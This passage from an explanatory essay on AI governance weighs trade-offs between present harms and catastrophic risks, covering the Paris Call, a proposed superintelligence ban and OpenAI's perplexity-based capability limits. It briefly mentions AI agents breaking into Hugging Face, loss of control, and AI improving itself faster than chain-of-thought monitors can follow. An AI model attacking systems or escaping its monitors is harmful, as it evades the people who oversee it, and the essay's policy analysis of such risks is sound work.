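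| Restricting cyber abilities | Fewer capable attackers, but weaker defences against the rest | Weaker defences against ordinary theft and blackmail |
| Monitoring users | Less misuse, but more information for a repressive government | Millions of people lose some privacy |

The claim fits open weights best, because both of the largest dangers there are catastrophic. Restricting open weights could even reduce one present harm, because people who run a model themselves can remove the labels that identify its images as AI-generated. Monitoring is a clear exception, because every user would immediately lose some privacy in return for protection against an attack that might never come. Restricting cyber abilities doesn't fit the claim well either, because the conflict is mainly between two ways of reducing the same risk.

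Mowshowitz's claim that preventing catastrophe rarely makes present harms worse also depends on counting concentrated power as a catastrophic risk. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors listed it among the ongoing harms that they said the 2023 pause letter ignored. If they are right, a licensing system that favoured the largest companies would make a present harm worse to prevent a catastrophe.

Many other policies cause neither kind of conflict. Filtering a school's air, for example, doesn't give anyone more power or expose anyone's conversations. Mowshowitz may therefore be right about most policies, but the exceptions include some of the main proposals for preventing misuse.

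### Is slower AI research a benefit or a cost?

The Center for AI Safety hoped that oversight of training data would both reduce bias and slow AI research, but someone who wants less bias may not want slower research.

Suppose new rules require better training data for a cancer-detection tool because it misses too many tumours in dark-skinned patients. The rules delay the next version by three months. That version would have caught 200 more cancers a month than the current one, so the delay means 600 missed cancers. The better data then helps the new version catch 50 more cancers a month than it would have without the rules, so it would take a year to make up for the delay.

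The doctor might still support the rules, but would see the three months as a drawback. Someone who fears losing control of AI would agree with the doctor about what the rules do, but could see the same three months as valuable time to prepare.

The rules could have other drawbacks for people who care about bias. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restricting automated decisions may return them to people, who have their own biases. Compliance costs could also drive smaller data suppliers out of the market. And if developers bought their data from brokers abroad instead, the rules might neither reduce bias nor slow research.

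A legislature could separate the two aims by requiring bias checks only on data for uses such as hiring, lending and medicine, which would probably slow frontier research very little. Safety advocates could separately ask for a rule requiring developers to filter dangerous material out of their training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, and performed just as well on unrelated tasks.

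Filtering has limits, because an attacker can still give the model the missing information, and researchers don't yet know exactly which material produces which abilities. Filtering might also make the model less useful to people who study dangerous viruses to stop them. But it would reduce a catastrophic risk without relying on a general slowdown.

### Three questions to ask before adopting a policy

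Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models shows how officials could look for a conflict before they adopt a policy:

1. **Which risk rises?** Mandatory testing could concentrate power, because small developers might not be able to afford it.
2. **By how much?** If the tests cost $5 million, they would add 1% to a $500 million training budget but 50% to a $10 million one. Officials could estimate how many developers would give up, and compare that loss with the harm from the dangerous releases the tests would probably stop.
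3. **Can design offset it?** Amodei would exempt less capable models. A government could also pay for small developers' tests and set a deadline for each decision, so that officials couldn't block a release by doing nothing.

Officials will often have to guess the answer to the second question. If they could be badly wrong, they should prefer a policy they can reverse. A testing law could expire after two years unless legislators renewed it, but nobody could recall a dangerous model that had been released untested. The expiry date would offer less protection if the largest companies had by then become powerful enough to get a law that suited them renewed.

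## Are policies that everyone can support strong enough?

Critics worry that policies everyone supports are usually too weak to prevent a catastrophe. An agreement that everyone must sign can't be stricter than its most reluctant member will accept. Suppose five AI companies are deciding how long to test each new model before release, and the longest periods they would accept are 1, 4, 6, 8 and 12 weeks. If all five have to agree, the standard will be one week. Leaving out the most reluctant company would raise it to four weeks, but that company could then release its models first and take customers from the rest.

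### Jack Clark's doubts about "no regret" policies

In his newsletter of 24 March 2025, *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark listed four policies he had promoted: outside testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at frontier developers. He called them "no regret" actions because they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. But he thought they would "almost certainly not" be enough if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

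Clark then described stronger actions that people might regret if powerful AI took longer to arrive. Extreme security would hinder spies, but it would also make a laboratory's staff miserable and slow their research. Requiring outside testing before a model's release could provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047. Publicly demonstrating how criminals could misuse AI might persuade politicians to act, but it could also give criminals ideas, and people might ignore later warnings if nothing happened.

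His "no regret" label covers uncertainty about dates but not disagreement about risks. Chip factories and power stations would speed up AI development, so someone who fears loss of control might regret them on any timeline.

Opinions about the costlier actions can also change. Clark had considered compulsory testing "extremely costly". Twenty months later, on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Clark's company, called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

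Clark's argument is a reason to add stronger measures while keeping the modest ones. Outside testers would still be useful in 2027, even if they couldn't prevent a catastrophe on their own. Clark's argument is a more serious objection if agreeing on a modest policy makes a stronger one harder to get.

### How an agreement can go wrong

Stix and Maas, who recommend incompletely theorized agreements, admit that this could happen. They describe three ways in which such an agreement can fail.

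Such an agreement can break down when circumstances change, because people who never discussed their reasons may not know how far they agree. Suppose one group supports testing new models because it wants to find bias, and another because it wants to know whether they could help someone make a bioweapon. The groups cooperate until a model passes every bias test but fails the weapons test. The first group may want the company to release it, especially if it is fairer than the model it would replace, while the second wants the company to hold it back. The coalition against preemption divided in a similar way after sponsors narrowed the federal bill.

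People can also agree too soon. Stix and Maas call these agreements a "stopgap" and warn that settling on one policy might end a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. In the earlier payoff example, a government that immediately accepted the weaker shared policy might never notice that splitting the money would prevent more harm.

The third danger is vagueness. Two groups might think they have agreed on a policy when they have only agreed that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, because people stop discussing their differences without getting a working policy. They recommend tying each agreement to something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

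### What the Paris Call promises

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI; and four civil society organisations.

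ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes what they promised:

- Developers will tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build ways to shut them down.
- Signatories will publish test results that aren't sensitive, in a standard format and in one public repository.
- They will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control.
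- Governments will give whistleblowers secure channels and clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

This is more specific than a promise of responsible AI. Anyone will be able to check whether the repository exists and which companies have put results in it.

But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Without a deadline, a company that had published nothing by 2029 could say it was still preparing. Without a common limit, one company could release its model and another could hold its model back after both got the same alarming result on the same bioweapon test, and neither would have broken the agreement.

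The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacked means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, said he had no objection to anything in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

The call is also narrower than a policy for all AI risks. Its evaluations will concentrate on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They would do very little to help a jobseeker rejected by biased software.

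The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, so its weak terms did not win the universal support that might have justified them. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI. Trump called that agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*). Together, the two agreements cover the leading American developers but no Chinese companies.

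Governments have also had time to do better. They and the AI companies had agreed that a summit in Paris in February 2025 would define "red lines", levels of risk that would require an international response. According to TVC News, the summit moved away from that goal, and Britain refused to sign its declaration, partly because it included too little on how to govern AI globally. Twenty-one months later, the Paris Call still contained no common limits.

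### Would a ban reduce every risk at its source?

Some people think the best shared policy is a much stronger one, which is to stop building more capable AI. More capable systems could make fraud more convincing, weapons easier to design, and more workers redundant. They could also give more power to whoever controlled them and be harder to control. A rule against building such systems would hold back all of these dangers at once, and officials wouldn't have to decide which was worst or develop a separate test for each.

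A ban on developing superintelligence has drawn support from a wide range of people. In October 2025 more than 700 public figures signed a statement calling for one, to last until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the Pope's adviser on AI, according to InfoCom's *Νομπελίστες και ερευνητές ζητούν την απαγόρευση της «υπερνοημοσύνης»* (2025). In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, about 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe or controllable.

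In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

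That month, the libertarian magazine Reason objected in a headline that the bill would "criminalize today's AI". Any ban on superintelligence has this difficulty. A law that applied only once superintelligence existed would be too late, so legislators have to forbid some earlier step, and the earlier that step is, the more ordinary AI they will outlaw.

A ban might reduce many risks, but it doesn't have everyone's support. On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His government would have to enforce an American ban, and would probably have to negotiate an international one.

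Winter and Bullock argue that restricting AI research only in democracies might not lower the long-term chance of a catastrophe, because the research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail (Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*). They had an obvious interest in saying so, but a ban that depended on inspecting every large data centre would give the inspectors a great deal of power.

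### Which harms would continue during a halt?

Stopping new models would do nothing about the ones people already use. Workday's software could go on screening applicants, and a hospital could keep using a tool that misses most cases of sepsis. Many programs that make decisions about people use decades-old statistical methods, so halting frontier development wouldn't affect them. Criminals could keep making sexual deepfakes with open-weight models they had already downloaded. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also ran on models OpenAI had already built.

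Some of these harms could grow even if the technology stopped improving. Suppose criminals steal $1 billion a year with today's voice-cloning tools. If twice as many criminals learned to use the same tools, losses could reach $2 billion a year.

The benefits people would give up depend on what the law bans. A ban on superintelligence alone could still let companies build narrower tools for finding drugs or reading scans, while a pause on all new models would delay those tools. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, point to AI's growing role in scientific discovery and medical research (People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). Winter and Bullock write that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They compare strict AI rules to the rules on nuclear power, and they think the nuclear rules caused hundreds of thousands of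 deaths by leaving people to breathe more polluted air.

As a made-up example of the trade-off, suppose new models would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a one-year pause would delay it by a year. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the pause would save as many lives, on average, as the delay would lose if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000.

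That looks easy to achieve to anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%. But a pause lowers the chance only if people use the year well, for instance by finding better ways to monitor AI. If they didn't, they would face the same danger a year later, and 100,000 people would still have died because the treatment was delayed.

### Could developers agree on a limit?

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed something between a voluntary promise and a ban. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want the industry to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Before crossing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether the developer could reliably monitor its model's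 behaviour.

They would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity would be 10. If it improved to one in five, its perplexity would fall to 5. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum that no developer could go below without permission.

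A number like this would fill one of the gaps in the Paris Call, because two companies with the same result would have to make the same decision. It would also keep companies from losing ground by being careful, since every developer would have to stop at the same point. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

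Perplexity may be the wrong measure to limit, however. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit on predicting text and still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan thought the limit would push companies towards this method. That could encourage them to build better agents, the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face.

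The proposal is also unfinished. It builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested that one milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he didn't define the milestone or say who would verify that a company had reached it. He didn't name the first limit either. OpenAI's leaders had already suggested a collective limit on the growth of AI's abilities in May 2023, and three and a half years later the idea still has no figure.

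Like a ban, a limit on the most capable models would do little about biased hiring software or existing deepfakes, which would need separate laws.

### Can governments start small and get tougher later?

Winter and Bullock propose radical optionality, which means taking modest measures now that make strong ones possible later. They think governments that start preparing only when the danger is unmistakable will probably miss their chance to respond proportionately. They also suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. But they accept that preparation might no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers had begun to appear.

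Their strategy depends on somebody noticing when that point has come. The Hugging Face break-in was an early test, and no law had defined such an event as a reason to act. California considered it too minor even for a compulsory report. In a joint statement in September, twenty countries mentioned AI systems breaking into real-world computers. The White House Accord and the Paris Call came next. Almost four months after Hugging Face announced the attack, the main results were a few weeks' restraint by two companies and two sets of unenforceable promises. California's lawsuit followed a week later. This is only one case, but it suggests that officials should decide beforehand what would count as a warning and what they would do about it.

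Someone also needs the power to act. Winter and Bullock's programme would give officials more information and staff, but no wider emergency powers. The US government can already act very fast, as its June order to Anthropic showed, but that order relied on export controls, not a law about dangerous AI. The 20 countries suggested an international institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". But a meeting of states would not stop a company from training a model, and the United States opposes international control of AI.

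Whether officials would have time to act depends on how early the warning comes and how long the response takes. Suppose AI systems cross an agreed warning level in June 2027, and officials need two months to confirm it. If legislators then take a year to pass a law, and a new agency takes two more years to hire its staff, nobody can enforce the law until August 2030. If the law and the agency already exist, officials can act in August 2027.

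Preparation would be decisive if the serious danger came in 2028 or 2029, but even a well-prepared government would act too late if it came in July 2027. Pachocki thinks that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these advances could outpace progress in monitoring. A lower warning level would give officials more time but also cause more false alarms.

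An if-then rule, which Winter and Bullock also recommend, could be strong and still win broad support. Suppose a law would halt training at any company whose AI was improving itself faster than people could monitor, and a halt would cost 100 units. Someone who expects slow progress might put the chance of a halt within five years at 5%, so by their estimate the law's expected cost is only 5 units. Someone who puts the chance at 60% might support the law because they think it will probably be needed. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* already agree that people should watch for companies secretly using AI to improve their AI rapidly.

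That support might not last. If the first person came to think a halt was 60% likely, the expected cost would rise to 60 units and they might change their mind. Legislators would therefore do better to pass such a law while many people still doubt that it will ever apply. The companies it would stop will be harder to persuade, and they would probably argue over where to set the trigger.
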